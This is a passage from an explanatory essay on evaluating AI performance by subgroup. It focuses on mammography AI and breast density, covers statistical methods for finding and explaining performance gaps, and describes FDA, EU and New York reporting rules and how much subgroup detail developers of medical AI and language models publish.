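The researchers tested SureMap on speech recognition and on tables of personal data. With one customer's data, it was always competitive with the best earlier methods and clearly better in some tests with combined traits. Using several customers' data significantly improved accuracy in every test, and even one additional customer helped. Of the methods tested, only SureMap with several customers' data consistently did better than both of the simplest approaches, which are using each group's own average and using one average for all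 groups.

These methods gain accuracy by moving extreme results towards those of other groups, which can hide a real weakness. In the speech data, structured regression lowered the estimated error rates for Black men, who had the highest, and raised them for White women, who had the lowest. If the true sensitivity in the example above is 40%, an estimate of 65% is dangerously reassuring.

The risk is smaller if the related groups share the weakness. Evaluators should therefore compare a hospital's category d result with category d results elsewhere, as SureMap does, rather than with the hospital's own average. The risk is greatest for a small group with a problem that no other group has. Evaluators who use these methods should also report the original counts, so readers can see that the AI found four out of ten cancers.

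### Searching for weak subgroups

An evaluator can only name subgroups that someone has thought of. In *Breast area affects the performance of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm*, Barre, Ren and colleagues (2026) identified breast area, a property that few people would have listed in advance. In principle, software could find such groups by searching all the recorded properties of the cases.

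A decision tree can help find groups of cases on which the system performs poorly. The program tries many ways of dividing the cases in two, for example by age, breast area or make of machine. It keeps the division that best separates the system's errors from its correct answers, then repeats the process within each part. It might identify a group such as women over 70 with large breasts whose images came from one older machine. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* recommends such methods for exploratory work because they can suggest causes of poor performance as well as the groups affected.

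The search will also find groups that score low only by chance. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on every subject, and an evaluator divides 5,000 questions at random into 100 groups of 50. The worst group will typically have about 11 wrong answers, a score of 78%.

The evaluator can check by searching for the weakest group in one half of the data and testing that group in the other half. In this example, the group's score would probably return to about 90%, whereas a real weakness would remain. The second test needs no correction for the thousands of divisions the program tried, because it involves only one group.

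Even a real weakness may have an unclear cause. If everyone with glasses was photographed in bad light, an evaluator can't tell from those photographs whether the glasses or the lighting caused the errors. The evaluator needs new photographs in which the two occur separately.

### Equal sensitivity in each category but unequal averages

A gap too large to be due to chance may still come entirely from case mix. In the next table, two populations have the same sensitivity in each density category, taken from the Kniss study, but their cancers are distributed differently across those categories.

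| Category | Sensitivity in both populations | Share of cancers, population 1 | Share of cancers, population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 92.8% | 10% | 5% |
| b | 90.1% | 50% | 25% |
| c | 81.0% | 35% | 45% |
| d | 61.8% | 5% | 25% |
| Overall sensitivity | | 86% | 79% |

The system would detect cancer equally well in women of the same breast density from either population. But if the populations were two ethnic groups, an evaluator who looked only at overall sensitivity might conclude that the system was biased against population 2. Retraining it on more images of women from that population might not help.

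The gap still matters because mammography would miss 21% of the cancers in population 2 and 14% in population 1. Knowing that density explains the difference helps a health service choose a response, such as offering MRI to women with extremely dense breasts.

### Why equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness

In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Pfohl and colleagues show that this problem is general. They consider a model that predicts as well as its inputs allow, so that it gives each person the true probability of having the disease. Even this model will usually perform unequally across groups that differ in their health or circumstances, and more data would not change that.

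In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 people, 250 of whom have a disease, and the model flags everyone whose risk is above 25%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half | 500 people at 2%: 10 ill | 500 people at 20%: 100 ill |
| Higher-risk half, flagged | 500 people at 48%: 240 ill | 500 people at 30%: 150 ill |
| Sensitivity | 240 of 250 (96%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Specificity | 490 of 750 (65%) | 400 of 750 (53%) |

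The disease is equally common in both groups, the threshold is the same and every risk estimate is correct. Sensitivity still differs by 36 percentage points because the signs of disease separate ill people from healthy ones more clearly in group 1. The developer could reduce the gap by making the model worse for group 1, which would help nobody. Lowering the threshold for group 2 to 20% would find all its cases, but it would also flag everyone in the group who doesn't have the disease.

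Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the ordinary results by subgroup. The evaluator takes the results for the whole population and weights them to match the subgroup in some respect, such as its mix of breast density. Then:

unexplained gap = the subgroup's actual performance − the population's performance after weighting

In the example of two populations with different densities, weighting by density would leave no unexplained gap. If population 2 also had lower sensitivity within the density categories, the unexplained gap would be negative.

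The right factor to match depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which factor, when matched, should remove the gap.

| How the groups differ | Example | What to match |
|---|---|---|
| Some inputs are more common in one group, but the same inputs imply the same risk | One group is older, and age affects risk equally in both | The inputs |
| The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | One group has more cancers, with similar images | Whether people have the disease |
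| The same inputs imply different risks | An unrecorded exposure is more common in one group | The model's risk score |
| The disease looks different | Tumours are harder to see in one group | The model's risk score |

Matching by disease works only if the model does not use group membership, while matching by risk score works if the model uses it and predicts as well as possible for each group. When the groups differ in several of these ways at once, matching by risk score is again the right choice.

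Matching by risk score checks whether a score means the same thing in every group. In each group, about 30% of the people to whom the model gives a 30% risk should have the disease. The model in the invented example passes this check despite the large gap in sensitivity.

A bad model can also pass this check. If the model gave everyone in the example a risk of 25%, its scores would be right on average in both groups, but it could not distinguish ill people from healthy ones. The check can therefore supplement results by subgroup but cannot replace them.

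Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance when the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted whether someone had public health insurance. For insurance, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. Apparently, people with the same inputs otherwise had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group.

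The method depends on three strong assumptions: the data represent the people on whom the system will be used, the recorded outcomes are correct, and accurate predictions benefit those people. An accurate prediction can still do harm if an institution uses it badly, as the dispute over police watchlists suggests.

Even a careful comparison can give the wrong answer if a case's inclusion in the data depends on both its outcome and its inputs. Interval cancers show how this could happen. In the Norwegian study led by Marthe Larsen, they occurred at a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 examinations in the least dense group and 3.1 per 1,000 in the densest, according to AuntMinnieEurope. An evaluator who received the data without these cancers could not tell from the remaining cases that any were missing.

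Pfohl and colleagues also warn that their comparison may be misleading for a poor model. An AI reader trained on too few dense mammograms would do badly on them in every country. Weighting by density would then explain the gap between two countries, although better training could have reduced it.

Testing a second system on the same cases can help show whether a gap is avoidable. Idemia's face recognition algorithm had no gaps at suitable thresholds on the photographs where Cognitec's had large ones, so the photographs did not make those gaps inevitable. But radiologists and several AI systems all do worse in extremely dense breasts, so that gap is probably harder to avoid.

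### Density and race in one AI model

*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tried to separate the effects of density and race in real data. The researchers trained a neural network on small sections of mammograms from Emory Healthcare to recognise those that radiologists had marked as possibly abnormal, then tested it on 13,390 sections from 5,404 patients. A false positive was therefore a section that the network flagged but no radiologist had marked, not a false alarm for a whole examination.

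The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The table shows their adjusted results for false positives.

| Group | Compared with | Relative risk of a false positive | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category b | Category a | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.56 |
| Category c | Category a | 1.89 | 1.56 to 2.25 |
| Category d | Category a | 2.49 | 1.93 to 3.05 |
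| Black patients | White patients | 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.17 |
| Patients of other races | White patients | 0.99 | 0.84 to 1.14 |
| Patients over 70 | Patients under 50 | 0.94 | 0.76 to 1.14 |

Density strongly predicted false positives, while race and age did not. The difference between Black and White patients was not significant even before adjustment (P = 0.153), so these results do not show that density explained a racial gap.

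The differences for patients of other races and for older patients appeared highly significant before adjustment but not after. However, the unadjusted P-values are unreliable because the researchers drew 200 random resamples of their test data and compared the groups with a t-test that treated the results as independent observations. The resamples all reuse the same patients, so drawing more of them makes the P-value smaller without adding information about patients. With 200 resamples, the standard error in such a test is about 14 times too small.

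In an earlier version of the study, *Multivariate Analysis on Performance Gaps of Artificial Intelligence Models in Screening Mammography*, Zhang, Brown-Mulry and colleagues (2023) report applying a Bonferroni correction to these tests. That does not solve the problem, because the correction assumes that each P-value is valid. Some of the apparent racial and age gaps may have disappeared because the second analysis used a sounder test, not because it accounted for density.

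The result for density is much more reliable because it comes from the adjusted analysis and the effect is large. But density did not predict which abnormal sections the network missed. Among those sections, the network's clearest weakness was architectural distortion, where tissue looks pulled out of shape. It recognised 81% of sections with distortion, compared with 93% of all abnormal sections.

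An adjusted figure helps a developer see what to fix, but it can be the wrong figure for judging the burden on patients. If women in one ethnic group have denser breasts and the AI gives more false alarms in dense breasts, these women will have more false alarms. Adjusting for density removes that difference from the results, even though the women still get the extra false alarms. Herlihy and colleagues make the same point about speech recognition, where poor recording quality might explain why a system fails one group, but the failures would be just as harmful.

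This study also does not show that race is irrelevant to mammography in general. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes another study, of diagnostic mammography, which doctors use to investigate symptoms or an abnormal screen. The rate of missed cancers was 12% higher in Black women than in White women. The odds of a missed cancer were 46% higher in density category c and 86% higher in category d than in fatty breasts. Those findings concern missed cancers, not an AI model's false positives, and unequal access to further imaging may have contributed to the racial difference.

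### The objection that subgroups are endless

Testing many subgroups will probably turn up some alarming gaps by chance, so a gap alone may prove little. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven properties of how a mammogram was taken, including compression force, breast thickness and X-ray exposure. Even with only two levels per property, there would be 128 combinations, or 512 after dividing them by the four density categories. Testing all 512 groups at the usual 5% level would produce about 26 significant gaps by chance.

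This argument is strong against testing every possible group and publishing the worst result, but weak against reporting a few groups chosen beforehand. Comparing every pair within four density categories, three age groups and two makes of machine takes ten comparisons, and a large study can correct for that many and still have adequate statistical power.

Some gaps are also too large for the number of comparisons to matter. The difference between categories a and d in the Kniss data is nearly five standard errors, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 comparisons.

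Repeating the study is an even better test, because chance seldom produces the same gap twice. Sensitivity was lowest in category d in every large screening study described earlier, across five countries, different methods of grading density and follow-up periods from one year to more than three. By contrast, Black women had excess false alarms with ProFound AI but not with Lunit's software at Emory. That gap may be real for ProFound AI, but a hospital considering the product would need a second test on new patients to know.

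## What AI developers must report by subgroup, and what they do report

Few hospitals can test an AI mammogram reader on hundreds of cancer cases from their own patients before buying it, so most rely on the maker's figures. US regulations require makers of cancer-detection software to test it on important subgroups and describe the results in the product's labelling. Public summaries can omit those results. Most developers of language models publish little about performance by subgroup.

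### US rules for radiology AI

A company usually brings AI mammography software to the US market through a 510(k) notification, in which it shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA also sets "special controls" for each type of software, which specify the tests the company must run and what the labelling must contain.

Most AI for mammograms falls under three FDA device types. Their rules appear in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*; in *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")*, from AGORA, an archive of AI laws; and in a copy of an FDA clearance posted by Innolitics, a consultancy.

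| Regulation | What the software does | Factors the rule gives as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Judges how suspicious an area looks | Lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage, imaging equipment |
| 892.2070 | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage, imaging equipment |
| 892.2090 | Does both | Anatomy, patient demographics and medical history, user experience, imaging equipment |

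All three impose much the same duties concerning subgroups:

- The test set must contain enough cases from "important cohorts" for the maker to estimate performance, with a confidence interval, in each one.
- The labelling must warn of situations in which the software may perform worse than expected, including "for certain subpopulations".
- The labelling must summarise the testing, including sub-analyses "stratified by relevant confounders", which here means factors that could affect performance.

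None of the rules mentions breast density, but it is clearly an anatomical or organ characteristic. It affects performance more than most such characteristics do, so a developer of mammography AI would struggle to argue that it is irrelevant.

The rules set no minimum number of cancers for a subgroup and do not specify how finely to divide density, leaving both to the maker. The full phrase is "sub-analyses on case distributions", which a maker could read as requiring only a count of the cases in each subgroup. The testing requirement suggests a stricter reading, since there would be little reason to collect enough cases for a confidence interval and then publish only the count.

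A rule from June 2026 is more explicit. It covers software that takes measurements from medical images and that the maker plans to update, but not software that detects cancer. According to eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, the labelling must describe the demographics of the test data, give results with confidence intervals and include a version history with current performance. The same requirements would be useful for AI readers of mammograms, whose scores can change considerably between versions.

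### Two public summaries

A product's labelling goes to its users, so everyone else has to rely on the 510(k) summary, which the maker writes and the FDA publishes.

The FDA (2024) cleared version 2.1.0 of ScreenPoint's Transpara in November 2024. ScreenPoint had tested it on 10,207 examinations from seven EU countries and the United States, including 1,350 with cancer. At a specificity of 97%, its overall sensitivity was 80.8% on 2D mammograms and 78.4% on tomosynthesis.

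The company also analysed performance by ethnicity, age, tumour type and breast density. The summary gives the number of examinations and cancers in each subgroup, but not the sensitivity, specificity or AUC. It reports only that the results "do not show any deviations for specific sub-groups" and that performance met the algorithm's requirements, without defining a deviation or giving the requirements.

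A reader can work out from the counts how precise the missing figures would have been. The last column of the table assumes a true sensitivity of 80% in each subgroup.

| Subgroup | Cancers tested | 95% margin of error for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Density categories a and b | 572 | ±3 points |
| Density categories c and d | 719 | ±3 points |
| Women under 50 | 208 | ±5 points |
| Asian women | 57 | ±10 points |
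| Black women | 37 | ±13 points |
| Turkish women | 27 | ±15 points |

ScreenPoint could have published sensitivity in dense and non-dense breasts to within about three percentage points. The finding of no deviation for Black women means very little, because sensitivity could have been ten percentage points below average without the difference being statistically detectable. A reader who saw only the sentence about deviations would give the findings for breast density and for Black women the same weight.

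The summary also merges category c with category d, so even a published figure would not have shown the result for extremely dense breasts separately. If category d accounted for the same share of cancers as in Bergan's Norwegian data, it would have contained about 90 cancers, enough for a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

At least one row of the table is wrong. It lists 529 examinations of White non-Hispanic women, 728 of them without cancer.

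ScreenPoint's statement may be true even though Transpara's AUC fell as breast density increased in the large Norwegian study led by Marthe Larsen. That decline depended on interval cancers, and ScreenPoint's summary doesn't include the number of interval cancers among its 1,350 cancers. A test set of mostly radiologist-detected tumours could easily show no deviation.

The summary for version 1.2 of Lunit's tomosynthesis software contains even less about density. The FDA cleared the software in March 2026 after a test on 3,277 US examinations. According to the copy posted by Innolitics, the main requirement was that the lower end of the confidence interval for the overall AUC exceed 0.903. The software met it, with an AUC of 0.939 and an interval starting at 0.930. The summary lists breast composition among the clinical subgroups in the data but gives no case counts or results for the individual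 categories. The Emory researchers did publish the AUC of Lunit's tomosynthesis software in all four density categories.

The duty to summarise sub-analyses applies to the labelling, so these omissions do not show that either company broke the rules. A hospital considering one of these products should ask for the full labelling and look for sensitivity in category d. Patients and outside researchers usually have only the public summary.

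The gap is common across medical AI. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues examined the public documents for 692 devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2023. The documents gave the race or ethnicity of test participants for only 3.6% of the devices, and their age for fewer than one in five. Describing participants is a low standard, because a maker can meet it without giving results for any group.

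### A draft guidance and a refused exemption

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft published in January, gives more detailed advice. It recommends that makers collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, such as groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. Its appendices include an example of a model card (the short performance document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018) and an example of a public 510(k) summary that contains one.

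If makers followed that example, model cards would appear in public documents. But the advice is not binding even when final, and makers may use another approach that satisfies the law. The advice's emphasis on demographic groups could also lead a maker to report results by age and ethnicity but not by density, where the differences in AI performance have been larger and more consistent.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, to finish if resources allowed. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), it is among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, so the agency aims to finalise it by autumn 2027.

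Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to reduce review by exempting four types of radiology AI, including all three in the table above, from 510(k) notification under certain conditions. Makers would have assessed the risks of their own products and planned how to monitor them after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

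The petition argued in part that a company that had already obtained clearance for one product could be trusted to develop the next. The FDA replied that clearance of one device does not show that the company would use suitable methods for another. It had looked at every 510(k) notification cleared under one product code over several years. Reviewers had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many came from companies that already had a similar product on the market.

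That is strong evidence for keeping the review. If experienced companies regularly submit inadequate tests, then without the review some would probably sell products based on those tests.

The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist often doesn't know whether a patient has the disease when the software gives its result. With a screening mammogram, it may take a biopsy to find out whether a flag was correct. A weakness in extremely dense breasts would be even harder to notice, because each radiologist sees few cancers in such breasts.

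An exemption would also have freed makers from writing the public summaries for their 510(k) notifications. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. Although they often lack detail, these summaries are the main public record of how makers tested the devices.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, before and after the devices are sold. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as competency-based. Subgroup reporting will be harder to specify for these devices because a system that answers free-text questions has no short, agreed list of input types comparable to the four density categories.

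### Rules in Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them instructions covering accuracy and known risks. High-risk systems include many medical devices and hiring tools. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover performance for the specific people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used, but developers could dispute when this is appropriate. As with US labelling, the information goes to the buyer and not necessarily to the public.

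Under the original timetable, these duties were to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

New York City requires publication, but of a different kind of figure. Under its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the highest rate:

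impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of White men and 28% of Black women, the impact ratio for Black women is 0.7. The ratio compares selection rates but doesn't measure whether the selections were correct. In mammography, the equivalent would be publishing the recall rate for each density category without the sensitivity. The requirement to combine sex and ethnicity is a strength because it would expose a pattern like the one in the General Motors case.

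Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions. A broad duty to publish achieves little if those bound by it also decide whether it applies to them. Here, employers decide whether their own tools qualify, so outsiders cannot tell which employers are breaking the law and which are exempt.

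### Reporting guidelines for medical studies

Many scientific journals ask researchers to follow a reporting checklist for their type of study, and several checklists now have versions for AI. Under TRIPOD+AI (2024), which covers studies of prediction models, researchers should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. Under CONSORT-AI (2020), which covers randomised trials, they should describe any analysis of the system's errors and how they identified those errors.

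TRIPOD+AI comes closer to covering what a woman with dense breasts needs to know, but only if researchers count density as a key subgroup. People have to follow these checklists only when they submit to a journal that enforces them, and a company can sell an AI reader without publishing a study of it.

### What developers of language models publish

For language models, the nearest equivalent of labelling is the system card or model card, a report the developer releases with the model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 such reports and 248 later sources, the latter mostly by outside researchers. They scored each on how fully it covered seven topics, including performance disparity between groups.

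Reports scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail for a reader to understand the results. The table shows average scores for performance disparity and for sensitive content, such as hate speech, in the developers' own reports.

| Developer | Performance disparity | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience | 2.33 | 0.67 |
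| Cohere | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Mistral | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| Google | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| Meta | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Z.ai | 0.00 | 1.43 |

Most of the large companies reported more fully on sensitive content than on performance disparity. An interviewee told the researchers that this is because companies worry about their reputation, and offensive output threatens it more obviously than unequal performance does.

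Reporting on bias became less detailed over time, but reporting on performance disparity did not clearly change. The quarterly scores, weighted by number of models, averaged 0.61 for models released in 2023, 0.74 for 2024 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of 2025. All three averages are below the score for a vague mention.

Outside evaluations scored an average of 2.64 across all topics, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because the researchers searched for outside studies by topic. An outside study was usually included because it had evaluated the topic, whereas a developer's report counted even if it had not. The scores measure how much detail a report contains, not the quality of the evaluation.

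Some system cards break down results by subgroup. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gives a separate score for each of more than a dozen languages on the same translated exam questions.

### Publishing every result

Instead of choosing the subgroups themselves, developers can publish the result for every test case and let others group the results. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers both release case-by-case results and report performance by features of the problem that are likely to matter.

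Case-by-case results would let researchers examine AI performance in subgroups that fixed breakdowns leave out. Barre and colleagues identified breast area as a factor in AI performance only because they had results for individual examinations. A labelling rule written in advance would probably not have required a breakdown by breast area.

In his summary of the paper, Burnell cites an analysis that found that only 4% of papers in leading AI conferences and journals fully reported their evaluation results. Outsiders can sometimes rerun a test, but doing so is becoming more expensive, and many companies restrict access to their best models.

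Melanie Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, acknowledged that changing academic habits would not be enough, because companies do so much of the development. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research*, she suggests that approval like the FDA's for medical products might be the next step. Approval alone would probably not produce the reporting the paper calls for. The Transpara and Lunit products both went through FDA review, but their summaries contain no results by density, let alone case by case.

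### Rankings that users can re-weight

Once results are available for each case, users can also choose how to average them. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for doing this with data from LMArena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The data contained 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025.

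The researchers sorted the users' questions into 53 mid-level categories. About 30% of all questions were about software and AI, so the overall ranking gave a lot of weight to what programmers wanted. They compared the ranking in each category with the overall one, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing.

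MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. Its mathematics result was more than eight standard errors from what its other results would predict. A Bonferroni correction for all 2,809 combinations of model and category would require a z-score of only about 4.3, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

The tool lets a user select categories, give each a weight and see how the ranking changes. Clicking on a category shows real questions from it, which helps the user judge whether it resembles the intended work. In the researchers' example, a company building a tutoring app excludes programming and keeps school subjects. It finds that one model is strong in mathematics but weaker in history, while another performs more evenly.

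A hospital would make the same calculation if it weighted an AI reader's sensitivity by its own mix of breast densities. The hospital's data would be more reliable, because a biopsy or follow-up shows who had cancer, while LMArena's data show only which answer people preferred. Re-weighting changes how much each question counts but doesn't make the votes more accurate. When one answer to a math question was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. They also picked a winner in 79% of comparisons where the user had typed only a greeting.

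Companies might choose weights that favour a model they already prefer. Publishing the weights along with the ranking would at least make that visible. Jung and colleagues tried the tool with only ten people, so how most buyers would use it is still unknown.

### Developers' reasons for not reporting

The most common objection is that these evaluations take too many resources. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that designing new evaluations took an enormous amount of time, and another said that a non-profit organisation lacked the staff for them. A third said that such evaluations happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues more generally in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed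 rules for generative AI in medicine could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful products.

Cost is a good reason not to demand every possible breakdown, especially from small developers. Collecting the 360 cancers in extremely dense breasts needed for a margin of error of five percentage points is expensive. But much of the missing information would take almost no work to publish. ScreenPoint had already compared dense with non-dense breasts, so reporting the results would have added two rows to a table. If a benchmark's questions are labelled by type, a developer that has run it can calculate the score for each type without running the model again.

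Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing individual results than to releasing totals. A mammogram linked to a woman's age, ethnicity and diagnosis could identify her, but developers can report that software found 48 of 63 cancers in category d without identifying anyone. Totals for very small groups may still be risky, but developers can withhold them, and they would be too imprecise to be of much use. Burnell accepts that privacy sometimes rules out case-by-case release but notes that medicine and psychology have made progress on sharing data despite similar difficulties.

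Developers may also lack subgroup labels. In Lunit's test data, 617 of the 3,277 examinations were labelled "Not Hispanic or Latino". These were a majority of the examinations with a recorded ethnicity, so ethnicity must have been missing for more than 60% of the total. Results by ethnicity from such data could be misleading if the hospitals that recorded ethnicity differed from those that didn't.

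Missing labels are a much smaller problem for breast density, because US mammography reports already record it. Developers who lack labels for patients' personal characteristics can still report results by input and setting, and they can report how many labels are missing.

The remaining objection is that others will misuse the figures. Journalists or competitors may treat a chance difference as proof of bias, and a published weakness may become evidence in a lawsuit. One company interviewee said bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Confidence intervals and case counts would reduce honest misreadings. So would stating a test's purpose and the uses it is meant to inform, as the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to do in *What information should AI evaluators share?*

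Companies have a commercial reason to withhold subgroup results unless their rivals publish too, and better statistics will not change that. If one company publishes a sensitivity of 62% in category d and its rival publishes only an average of 86%, a careless buyer may choose the rival, even if the rival's software is worse. Reuel and colleagues suggest standard templates and legal protection for developers who report in good faith. Legal protection would help with lawsuits, but only a requirement that applies to every company would remove the advantage of withholding subgroup results.

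Developers can also meet a reporting requirement without telling readers anything useful, a risk Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. A developer required to report "by density" could comply by merging categories c and d, as ScreenPoint did in its analysis.
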